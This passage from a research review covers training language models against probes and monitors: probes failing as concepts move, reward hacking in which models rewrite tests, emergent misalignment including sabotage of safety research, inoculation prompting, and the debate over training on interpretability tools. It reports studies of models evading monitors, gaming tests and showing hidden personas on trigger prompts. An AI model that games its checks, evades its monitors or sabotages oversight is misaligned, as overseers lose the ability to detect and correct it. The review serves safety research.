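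That paper concludes that training against probes preserves monitoring, while Fel and colleagues found that it badly damaged the original probe. The two findings are compatible because the earlier paper tested new probes, trained from scratch on the finished models. Those probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before. Fel and colleagues also found that refitted probes worked. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones, while refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. A nonlinear probe added at most 0.04.

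Using an original probe from another layer would not have solved the problem. The penalty acted on layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because its gradient passes through all the earlier layers.

A concept's direction can also move without making the original probe fail, so measuring how far it has moved is no substitute for testing the probe. On Mistral, training with the frozen-copy reward turned the difference between the average harmful and safe activations by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. For example, if the averages first differ by 1 along the probe's direction and later also differ by 1.2 at right angles to it, the difference has turned by about 50 degrees, but the probe still measures a gap of 1.

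A working probe does not guarantee good behaviour either. After much longer training with the frozen-copy reward, the original probes still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and harmfulness was only 0.01, but Mistral answered just 40 percent of safe requests and Llama 58 percent.

### Three changes to a representation

Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which an original probe can lose a concept. They differ in which other probes at the same layer can still recover it:

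| What happened to the concept | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to another direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| Training erased it from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It persists in nonlinear form | Fails | Fails | Works |

In the three language-model experiments, the concept mainly moved, while the other two changes appeared in Waterbirds. The failure of every probe suggests erasure but doesn't prove it, because a more capable probe might still find something and the concept may remain readable at another layer. A concept in nonlinear form is a greater problem for a developer who relies on linear probes because later layers can still use it, as they can after repeated erasure.

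To explain why concepts move, Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network. A developer removes the direction that encodes an unwanted input and continues training, with the same direction removed throughout. The old encoding receives no gradient, so it stays as it was. But if the unwanted input helped with the task, a new encoding starts to grow along the remaining directions. With squared error, its initial speed is proportional to

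‖Pw‖ · |β|

where β is how strongly the best linear prediction depends on the unwanted input, and ‖Pw‖ is the size of the output weights along the remaining directions. The network needs those weights to use its permitted inputs, so this speed is usually far from zero.

The result can therefore depend on how long training runs. Suppose the permitted inputs have a correlation ρ close to 1 with the unwanted one. The network first recovers quickly, partly by relying more on the permitted inputs. After this phase, it relies on the unwanted input about half as much as it originally did, and about (1 − ρ)/2 of the extra loss caused by the removal remains, which is 5 percent for ρ = 0.9. Stopping there keeps much of the benefit with little extra loss, whereas training to the end restores the original reliance.

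This analysis covers cases where the task rewards using a concept that the developer has blocked. In the harmfulness runs where gradients passed through the probe, the penalty itself pushed the activations away from the original encoding.

Other researchers call such changes "obfuscation" or "evasion". Fel and colleagues use "circumvention" because they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that calculates the gradients. The linear network supports their choice, because it cannot plan or deceive, yet training still adjusts its weights to restore the blocked information, since this lowers the loss. A probe that fails after training is therefore not evidence that the model is trying to hide anything.

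### Other probe penalties on reward hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, penalised reward hacking in coding tasks where a model could rewrite the tests that graded it. They estimated a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure and the other described doing the work properly. Their most effective penalty multiplied a response's reward by

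1 − 2σ(z)

if its shortcut score was above the average for its group. Here z is the number of standard deviations above average, and σ is the logistic function, which is ½ at zero and rises towards 1. A response that passed the tests earned 3.5. If its score was one standard deviation above average, the penalty turned this into about −1.6.

The penalty reduced the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 99.9 to 24.9 percent. The model then solved 12.0 percent of new problems without access to the tests, compared with 1.2 percent after training without the penalty and 15.2 percent after training where hacking was impossible. Llama 3.2 3B and two Qwen models showed similar reductions in hacking. A simpler penalty based on another language model's reading of the responses reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking to 31.6 percent, so the internal score had only a modest advantage.

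Wu and Tang also checked whether the shortcut direction changed during reinforcement learning and found that it barely moved, but they compared models trained without the penalty. Their result therefore supports using the direction to detect hacking in ordinary training, but does not show whether the direction stays stable when a model is trained against the score.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested that directly and got less encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical questions and short biographies, with ten runs per setting. In coding, most runs with a simple probe penalty still learned to hack. The representation also drifted away from the probe, although no gradient passed through the probe's score.

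This conflicts with the finding that detaching the score largely protects the original probe. Wong and colleagues trained for up to 400 steps, compared with 150 in Countdown and 50 in the main harmfulness experiment. They also applied the probe to the model as it changed during training, and used a different kind of probe, trained on data from other tasks. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. In Countdown, the original probe lost some accuracy even when no gradients passed through its score, so in some settings detaching the score may only slow the damage.

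Wong and colleagues found more drift when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward, but weak penalties did not stop the hacking. Dropping the flagged responses from training instead of penalising them avoided the drift, although the model still learned to hack in some runs. With a more sensitive probe and easier problems, this method reduced sycophancy in the medical task to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. It helped much less with false claims in biographies, where a capable language model that read the text worked far better. A probe trained on examples from the coding task prevented hacking there, but the representation still drifted in new runs, so, as in Countdown, the probe could fail even when the model behaved better.

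Training on text can also make a behaviour harder for probes to detect, even when no probe was used in the training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* describes training a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of replies, ranked either by a probe or by a text classifier. Toxic replies fell from 23 percent to 14 percent with the probe's rankings and to 11 percent with the classifier's. Newly fitted probes then detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.93 in the probe-trained model but only 0.77 in the classifier-trained model. The experiment used one run per method and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still suggests that developers should test monitors after any training that changes the monitored behaviour.

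Changing the training problems affected reward hacking even without a probe. When Wong and colleagues added easier coding problems, the model learned to hack in 60 percent of the runs without a monitor, compared with all of them on the harder set. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly on an easier set, although Llama 3.2 3B still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Both models turned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower, which suggests that models turn to hacking when honest solutions earn too little reward.

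## Changing what the training examples teach

The same training examples often teach a useful skill and an unwanted trait together, so developers can't always prevent the trait by adding easier problems. Several methods keep the answers in the examples but change what the model still has to learn from them.

### Arithmetic in pirate speech

Goodfire's essay on intentional design gives the example of a text that works through simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer might want only the arithmetic.

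The essay shows how to look for both lessons in a single gradient, by giving each latent of a sparse autoencoder a score:

scoreᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i on a token, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A score far from zero means training on the text would push the model noticeably towards or away from the latent's concept. In the example, training affected latents for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also latents for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

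Deleting only the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, according to the essay. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explains why in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Components that support pirate speech exist all over the network, so if the developer removes those directions halfway through it, training uses a later component instead.

Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Let u and v be the amounts that two components add to how piratical the model's text is, and let the training text have a level of 1. The loss is

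½(u + v − 1)²

Ordinary training raises both u and v from zero to ½. If the developer deletes the gradient for u, then v alone rises to 1. Learning takes twice as long, and the model ends up just as piratical.

McGrath calls this "fighting backprop" (backpropagation). The alternative is to change the loss so that reducing it no longer pushes the network towards the unwanted trait. Neither the essay nor the interview gives measurements for the pirate example, but published work supports the general claim. In Fel and colleagues' linear network, a blocked input came back along another direction whenever that input helped with the task.

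### When blocking a concept can work

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has worked on one of these methods, argues that the block doesn't have to be unbreakable if the model can fit the examples in an acceptable way without the blocked concept. Breaking the block only has to be harder than learning the acceptable solution.

To see why, let n be the contribution of the acceptable solution and h the weight on a new encoding of the blocked concept, which is only a tenth as effective. The loss is

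½(n + 0.1h − 1)²

Gradient descent from zero ends with n at about 0.99 and h at about 0.1, so the new encoding supplies only 1 percent of the total. If there is no acceptable solution, n disappears from the formula and the new encoding grows until it supplies the whole total, though this takes about a hundred times as long. The pirate example belongs to this second case, because a model cannot predict pirate speech well without learning it.

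Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, suits cases where an acceptable solution exists. They use tools such as sparse autoencoders to find directions for unwanted concepts, then remove those directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, but not when they use the model afterwards.

The main test of concept ablation was on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Concept ablation reduced these answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task. A narrow habit of writing insecure code fits every training example, so the model can do well without a broad change in character.

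The method removes a direction, as the failed pirate repair did. That repair left other components that also produce pirate speech, but the solution left for the model to learn in the code example is the one the developer can accept.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait from outside during training, so that training does not push the weights to produce it. Suppose the weights contribute w to the trait, a temporary addition contributes e, and the examples again show the trait at a level of 1. The loss is ½(w + e − 1)², and training moves w to 1 − e. If w starts at 0 and e = 1, the loss is already zero and w does not move. When the developer removes the addition, the trait disappears too.

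In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an added instruction to show the trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The instruction went into the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. They then tested the model on other questions with a neutral prompt that asked only for helpful and concise answers:

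| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait mentioned | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Without inoculation, the model learned both traits together, so it rarely showed just one. When the training prompt asked for one trait, the model mostly learned the other, although no training example showed that trait alone. The result depended on the test prompt, and the share of answers in English capitals fell from 75 to 35 percent when the prompt no longer asked for concise answers.

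In another test, half of GPT-4.1's training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. Adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples made the fine-tuned model reliably answer in French.

The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". GPT-4.1 gave far fewer misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, reward hacking, or unusual tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described general malice and not those habits.

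An experiment with invented characters supports the explanation that the prompt supplies the trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers. After training with a standard prompt, the model spoke German even when told it was Bob. It still spoke Spanish as Bob if the training prompt was "You are Alice". That prompt had no such effect on a model that had not first learned which language Alice speaks.

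### How much the prompt prevents

Wichers and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let T* be the level of a trait in the training data and Tₛ the level that the instruction already produces before training. Then

change in the trait without the instruction = k · (T* − Tₛ)

where k is the fraction of what the model learns with the instruction that carries over when the instruction is absent. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the data. If k = 1, every training answer cheats, and the instruction already makes the model cheat 80 percent of the time, training adds only 20 percentage points of cheating without the instruction. In a test on eight traits with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes.

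The same formula applies to traits the developer wants. In one experiment, the training answers were playful and brief. When trained with a request for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In another, the answers were empathetic and playful, and training with a request for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. Playful answers already tend to be empathetic, so the request left little empathy to learn.

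Their main experiments covered four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the coding experiment, every training solution for Qwen 2 7B just returned the one visible test's expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. They suggest it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

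As the formula predicts, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented it better. Across four tests, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 cheat, so the formula predicts that they would not help, and they still did. Perhaps the model learned to follow them early in training, which the formula does not allow for.

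### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Both of these studies used fine-tuning on fixed answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models that learned to exploit coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When a prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

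Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the effect with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them. Models trained without inoculation had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 after learning to hack. Models trained with a prompt stating that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case scored close to models that had never learned to hack. The comparison used five runs per condition.

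In another replication attempt, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. The disagreement remains unexplained.

Preventing the hacking itself is harder, and the results are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models with a prompt that hinted at a loophole in the test of a number puzzle. The trained models used the loophole almost every time with the hint and almost never without it. But Wong and colleagues found only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

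Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

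The model's stated opinion of hacking was therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from hacking. Similar documents did work when they linked hacking to something new. When the documents said that reward hackers favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, the model gave more consequentialist answers after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from the model's original training. They tested one model and used far less text than its original training did.

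### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues (2025) supply the trait by changing activations instead of prompts. They use a persona vector, the difference between a model's mean activations on answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and on answers that do not. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. The vector is again the addition e, so fine-tuning should move the weights less in the same direction.

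In tests on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, preventative steering limited the increase in malice, sycophancy and hallucination caused by training on data that promotes these traits. The models kept most of their general knowledge. Subtracting the vector from a finished model also reduced the traits, but it lowered general performance more.

The method can apply to traits that are hard to describe in a prompt, but it needs a vector that captures the right trait. Adding the vector too strongly could also overshoot. In the formula for w, setting e to 1.5 gives w = −0.5, so the model would learn to oppose the trait.

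A later comparison by Kaczér and colleagues (2026) was less favourable to preventative steering with a vector for evil. It tested several defences against emergent misalignment, and the best was to mix in ordinary instruction-following examples, chosen because an aligned model would be likely to produce them and a misaligned model would not.

However, mixing in other data can leave misalignment that standard questions rarely reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, 25 percent were misaligned.

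### Prompts that bring the trait back

In the formula for w, adding e again after training restores the trait to its full level, so an inoculated model should show the trait when a user repeats the training prompt. This may be acceptable if nobody is likely to use that prompt, but other prompts can have the same effect.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

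The most extreme test mixed 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked to answer in that format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten runs.

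When the researchers used that instruction again in testing, the rate rose to almost 100 percent, so the inoculated models behaved worse with that prompt than the untreated models had without it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Results varied a lot between runs. With a different instruction, which asked for the answer of a well-known person from the twentieth century, the persona returned only under closely related prompts.

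Two features of reinforcement learning may reduce this problem. The first is that the model trains on its own answers. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. The inoculation prompt then made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

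The second feature is that the training text includes reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4 percent in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1 percent when the training answers included reasoning. The reasoning may help by giving a harmless explanation for each wrong answer. These experiments imitated parts of reinforcement learning but did not use it, so they do not show how much of the problem remains in models like Claude.

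Because the trait can return, it is unclear whether inoculation makes the model learn less of the trait or teaches it to show the trait only when the prompt resembles the one used in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) attribute part of the effect to the second possibility, which any fixed training prompt could cause. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a placebo prompt that Tan and colleagues wrote to resemble a working one did not prevent emergent misalignment. But in a small experiment by Bejjani (2026), the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it.

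A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts can't tell these possibilities apart. The held-out measure has to include prompts that resemble the training prompt, which are hard to choose without knowing the training data. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes one proposed fix, which is to include a secret password in the training prompt that the developer can block when people use the model.

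### Naming the trait

All of these methods require the developer to identify the unwanted trait, and small errors matter. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training conversations reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that requested praise reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

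Even the meaning of a training prompt doesn't reliably predict its effect on what the model learns. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. After training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. Adding a prompt about hating owls during training prevented this increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the numbers made the word "owl" more prominent in the model rather than teaching it a preference.

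A correctly named trait may still be hard to produce. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to produce bad advice or broader misalignment often failed, possibly because the original model refused. The researchers generated ten versions of one prompt, and "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

Inoculation can also make a model more likely to follow instructions that request the unwanted behaviour, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Preliminary results in two of their settings suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. However, inoculating against behaviour that the data did not contain caused no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks, so a developer can use the method as a precaution.

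A fixed prompt cannot help with a trait that nobody anticipated. Goodfire proposes that a language model inspect the gradient for each training example, shown as scores like those in the pirate example, and use written principles to choose what the network learns. Carrying out that choice requires an algorithm that does not work against backpropagation. Goodfire says such algorithms exist and can teach the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but its essay does not name them or report their results.

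In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gave safety and commercial reasons for not publishing everything. The company's researchers have since described several methods in detail, including the penalty that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy. That penalty targets one trait chosen in advance, so it is not evidence that a language model can choose well for every example. The essay also acknowledges that a developer could remove the pirate speech in more ordinary ways, such as generating arithmetic solutions without it.

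## Whether interpretability tools should be kept out of training

Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns from each gradient would use interpretability tools in training. Many AI safety researchers want to keep those tools out of training, because developers need them to check the finished model. The best-known version of this view is a rule called "the most forbidden technique", which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed in March 2025.

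### The rule and its premises

Suppose a model produces an output by some method, and a developer has a tool for inspecting that method. The tool might be a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a second model that reads the chain of thought. Mowshowitz's rule allows training on the output and forbids training on the method or on the tool's readings. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the rule and mostly agrees with it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The argument has three premises:

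1. The tool's reading is a proxy, so it catches some bad reasoning and misses some.
2. Training on the reading weakens its link to the reasoning, because a model can improve the reading by reasoning badly in a way the tool misses.
3. The developer relies on the tool to find out when a model misbehaves, and so loses the means to notice that the link has weakened.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the middle step of this argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". How often this happens is an empirical question. In experiments, some models have learned to evade the monitor they were trained against, while others have simply behaved better. If a model does evade its monitor, whether the developer can still detect the behaviour depends on what other tools are available.

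Anyone who defends the rule also has to explain why it allows training on outputs. A judge's rating of an answer is a proxy too, and a model can learn to write bad answers that look good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay about which measures developers should train on (CoT stands for chain of thought), describes the response of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who opposes training on ratings of outputs as well. Wentworth would rather learn enough about a model's internals to write the right goal into them directly, which the essay describes as much less likely to work.

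Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, defends the exception on the grounds that activations produce the chain of thought, which then shapes the final answer. A developer who trains on answers can still check the chain of thought and the activations. If the developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, the developer has no earlier stage to check.

### Holding one measure back

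A comment on the same essay, attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, contains a narrower rule: developers must keep at least one test out of training, and must not train on "anything remotely similar to it either". Kokotajlo sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, since good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for the held-out test, and would prefer to have several such tests.

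An example by Matt MacDermott, which the essay summarises, shows why holding a test back from training matters. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what the developer intends. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, gradient descent will probably make that change. A model that passes then still has only about a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

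If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing model is aligned:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average, which would be very expensive at the largest scale. The benefit also shrinks quickly if fewer of the ideas work to begin with. If 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. If all the ideas fail for the same reason, trying more of them does not help.

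The test also loses some of its value if the developer uses each result to decide how to train the next model, since this slowly optimises for the test by hand. Beren Millidge has suggested scrutinising models more closely with each round of revision, and abandoning the whole process if a test that was never used in training flags a possible problem.

### When two measures fail together

A held-out test helps only if it catches what the training measure misses. To extend MacDermott's example, suppose the developer trains on test A and holds back test B, which has the same pass rates. After training, every misaligned model passes A. Let c be the share of those models that also pass B. If training on A has not changed the share of aligned models, the chance that a model passing B is aligned is

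0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9c)

| Misaligned models that pass B after training on A (c) | Chance that a model passing B is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

In the top row, B is as useful as if the developer had never trained on A. In the bottom row, B detects nothing, and the chance is slightly below 10 percent because B still rejects one aligned model in ten.

Nobody knows c in advance. Two tools may miss the same cases from the start, as two probes would if both were built from examples that lacked the same kind of deception. A developer can look for this by comparing the tools' mistakes on the original model. But tools that make different mistakes at first may still get worse together once a developer trains on one of them, as when a penalty at one layer damaged the original probes at earlier layers. Measuring that requires knowing which of the trained models misbehave,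 and for a behaviour like deception, this is what the developer needed the test to find out.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying behaviours they can check in some other way. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* describes training a small model against one set of probes and checking it with separately trained probes kept out of training. Toxicity is visible in the text, so the researchers can tell whether a low probe score is accurate. But the design compares probes only with other probes, and a developer would also want to know whether quite different tools fail when the probes do.

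### Frozen probes and separate sets of tools

Neel Nanda agrees with Wentworth that all training puts pressure on some proxy, but draws the opposite conclusion. In an article that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length, Nanda argues that developers should choose among proxies based on evidence, and he has no objection in principle to using internal ones. Some things may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its text, such as whether it acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

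Nanda also objects to treating interpretability as a single tool that either works or breaks. If a developer trains a model against a probe whose weights are fixed, a new probe trained afterwards will probably work. Retraining the probe every 100 steps is more worrying, because it could teach the model to encode the concept in a form that such probes cannot read, as repeated erasure did with a small network. However, new probes still worked on the chat models that Libon and colleagues trained against a constantly updated probe. Nanda expects that retraining would also make the method better at changing behaviour, so the developer would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that new probes stop working.

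Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. A tool used in training runs at every step, so it must use little compute, and the company suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools can use much more compute. These could be activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model at length.

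Goodfire acknowledges that if all interpretability tools share some assumption about how networks represent things, they can differ only so much, and a model might evade all of them in the same way. It therefore puts more hope in flexible tools like activation oracles, which depend less on such assumptions. It calls all the potential solutions hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses them near a frontier training run. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probe still worked as a monitor after training, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that a second tool would have caught the failure if the probe had stopped working.

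### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes thinks that training language models on interpretability tools in any straightforward way is "almost definitely a very bad idea". The essay defends such training for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain. People feel bad when they learn that a friend they cannot see or hear is suffering. From this, Byrnes infers that the brain has an innate reward that responds to what a person believes, and that this reward must in some sense read the person's internal representations.

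This does not ruin the representations, Byrnes argues, because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, a thought or plan is a list of numbers b, and the brain scores how desirable it is as

desire = w · b

In a person, prediction errors train b, and the reward trains only w. A reward based on reading b can therefore change what the person wants without pushing b into a form that the reading would miss. Language models have no such division, so a reward can change any of the weights that produce the activations.

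On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction for the case where the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the detector. Nothing in the training pushes b to create the undetected plan. But if the system happens to try it, the reward will make that plan more likely next time, and a plan that partly avoids detection could be a step towards one that avoids it completely. The same weakness remains when a language model's developer detaches a probe's score.

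A reader of the essay suggested using gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen weights, to build the separation into a language model. It is unclear whether language models have separate weights for desires, or whether training could create them without making the model worse. Byrnes also notes that human social instincts are much less reliable in practice than they seem in theory, and calls the approach only "not-obviously-doomed".

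### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became heated in February 2026, when Goodfire published its essay on intentional design and announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the announcement, Goodfire described a platform with two main uses, one of which was designing models, and gave "interpretable training pipelines" as an example. Critics worried more about the business than about the research, because a company that earns money by helping the largest AI developers train on internal measurements has a reason to sell the method before anyone knows whether it makes interpretability tools useless for testing models.

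McGrath replied for Goodfire that the leading AI companies were unlikely to be important customers, because they would demand exclusive rights and could easily build the technology themselves. McGrath would endorse using such methods in a frontier training run only after finding a strong way to keep training and testing tools separate. However, McGrath declined to rule out those companies as customers, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. One critic answered that a large developer was more likely to buy Goodfire than to become a customer.

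Later in the year, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The report makes the critic's prediction look more plausible, but it is weak evidence about training on interpretability tools. It said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on whether neurons are readable.

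Researchers also disagree about how soon this could matter. Nanda expected that changing the software of a frontier training run would be too much trouble unless the benefit was large. Another researcher estimated that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would take a few days.

Schoen's objection applies to any developer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces a comment in which Schoen argues that laboratories treat a training method as safe for monitoring until someone proves otherwise, when they should have to show it is safe first. If a method seemed to cure reward hacking according to an internal detector, Schoen would expect companies to adopt it even without another detector they trusted. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily test whether a method hides bad behaviour, and that banning promising research because of untested assumptions also has a downside.

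### What laboratories have said they do

The labs' public statements mostly concern the chain of thought. According to the April 2026 essay, OpenAI (in its paper on deliberative alignment) and Sam Bowman of Anthropic (in a series of tweets) have both said that the judge that rates a model's answers in alignment training does not see the model's reasoning. The essay adds that Anthropic has nevertheless trained against the chain of thought by accident more than once. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose to apply R1's safety reward to the reasoning as well as the answer.

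A model's reasoning can still be part of its training even if the judge never sees it. Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, first trains it to imitate chains of thought that discuss those rules. According to the essay, this is fairly safe because imitation leaves the model little freedom to invent hidden reasoning. Schoen objects that OpenAI has not published evidence that the chain of thought remains as useful for monitoring after this training.

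According to the essay, developers seem to do little or no training against tools that read activations. If so, current practice is close to Mowshowitz's rule, though perhaps more because such training is inconvenient than because developers have accepted the argument.

### What would change each side's mind

Byrnes would drop the objection to training language models this way if interpretability became thorough enough to detect any bad reasoning, but thinks this is unlikely. Schoen would require only a detector kept out of training and reasons to believe that training has not compromised it. McGrath sets a similar condition for frontier use, so Goodfire and its critics disagree less on this point than the rule's name suggests.

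Nanda wants evidence that the method broke the evaluations without improving behaviour, or that it broke a tool developers really need, and not just proof that a representation changed. Nanda wrote that, apart from probes that detect misuse, researchers had not yet shown that reading a model's internals does anything important. If that is right, training on these tools risks less than Mowshowitz's rule assumes. But a developer who waits to protect the tools until they are clearly valuable may already have trained on them.

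The essay also allows for a careful argument about a particular training setup, and suggests that training against enough different measures at once might make good behaviour easier to learn than evading them all. Schoen answers that developers need a held-out measure to find out whether this has worked, and that if they give it up, they should admit that the situation is desperate.

One proposed experiment could inform both sides. Researchers would take a model with a known bad behaviour and several methods of detecting it, train the model against one method, and record how far the behaviour falls and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains. Repeating this for each method would show which ones can safely check one another. However, the behaviours would be planted by researchers, and these may be easier to find than behaviours that arise by themselves in a frontier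 model.

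## What the cases share and where they differ

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on when direct training goes wrong comes from comparing the cases described so far.

| Target behaviour | Proxy in training | What training found | Did the target behaviour appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle to a goal | Reward for heading towards it | Circles around the start | Only after further work on the reward |
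| Curiosity | Error in predicting what happens next | New places in most games, but also a television with random channels | Mostly where events were predictable |
| Careful reasoning | Longer text when the answer is wrong | Better answers at first, then repetition | Partly |
| Careful reasoning | None (reward for correct answers) | Longer reasoning and much higher accuracy | Probably |
| Readable neurons | Few strongly active neurons | Clearer strong activations, with other concepts hidden in weak ones | Partly |
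| Readable autoencoder latents | Low total activity | General latents with gaps | Partly |
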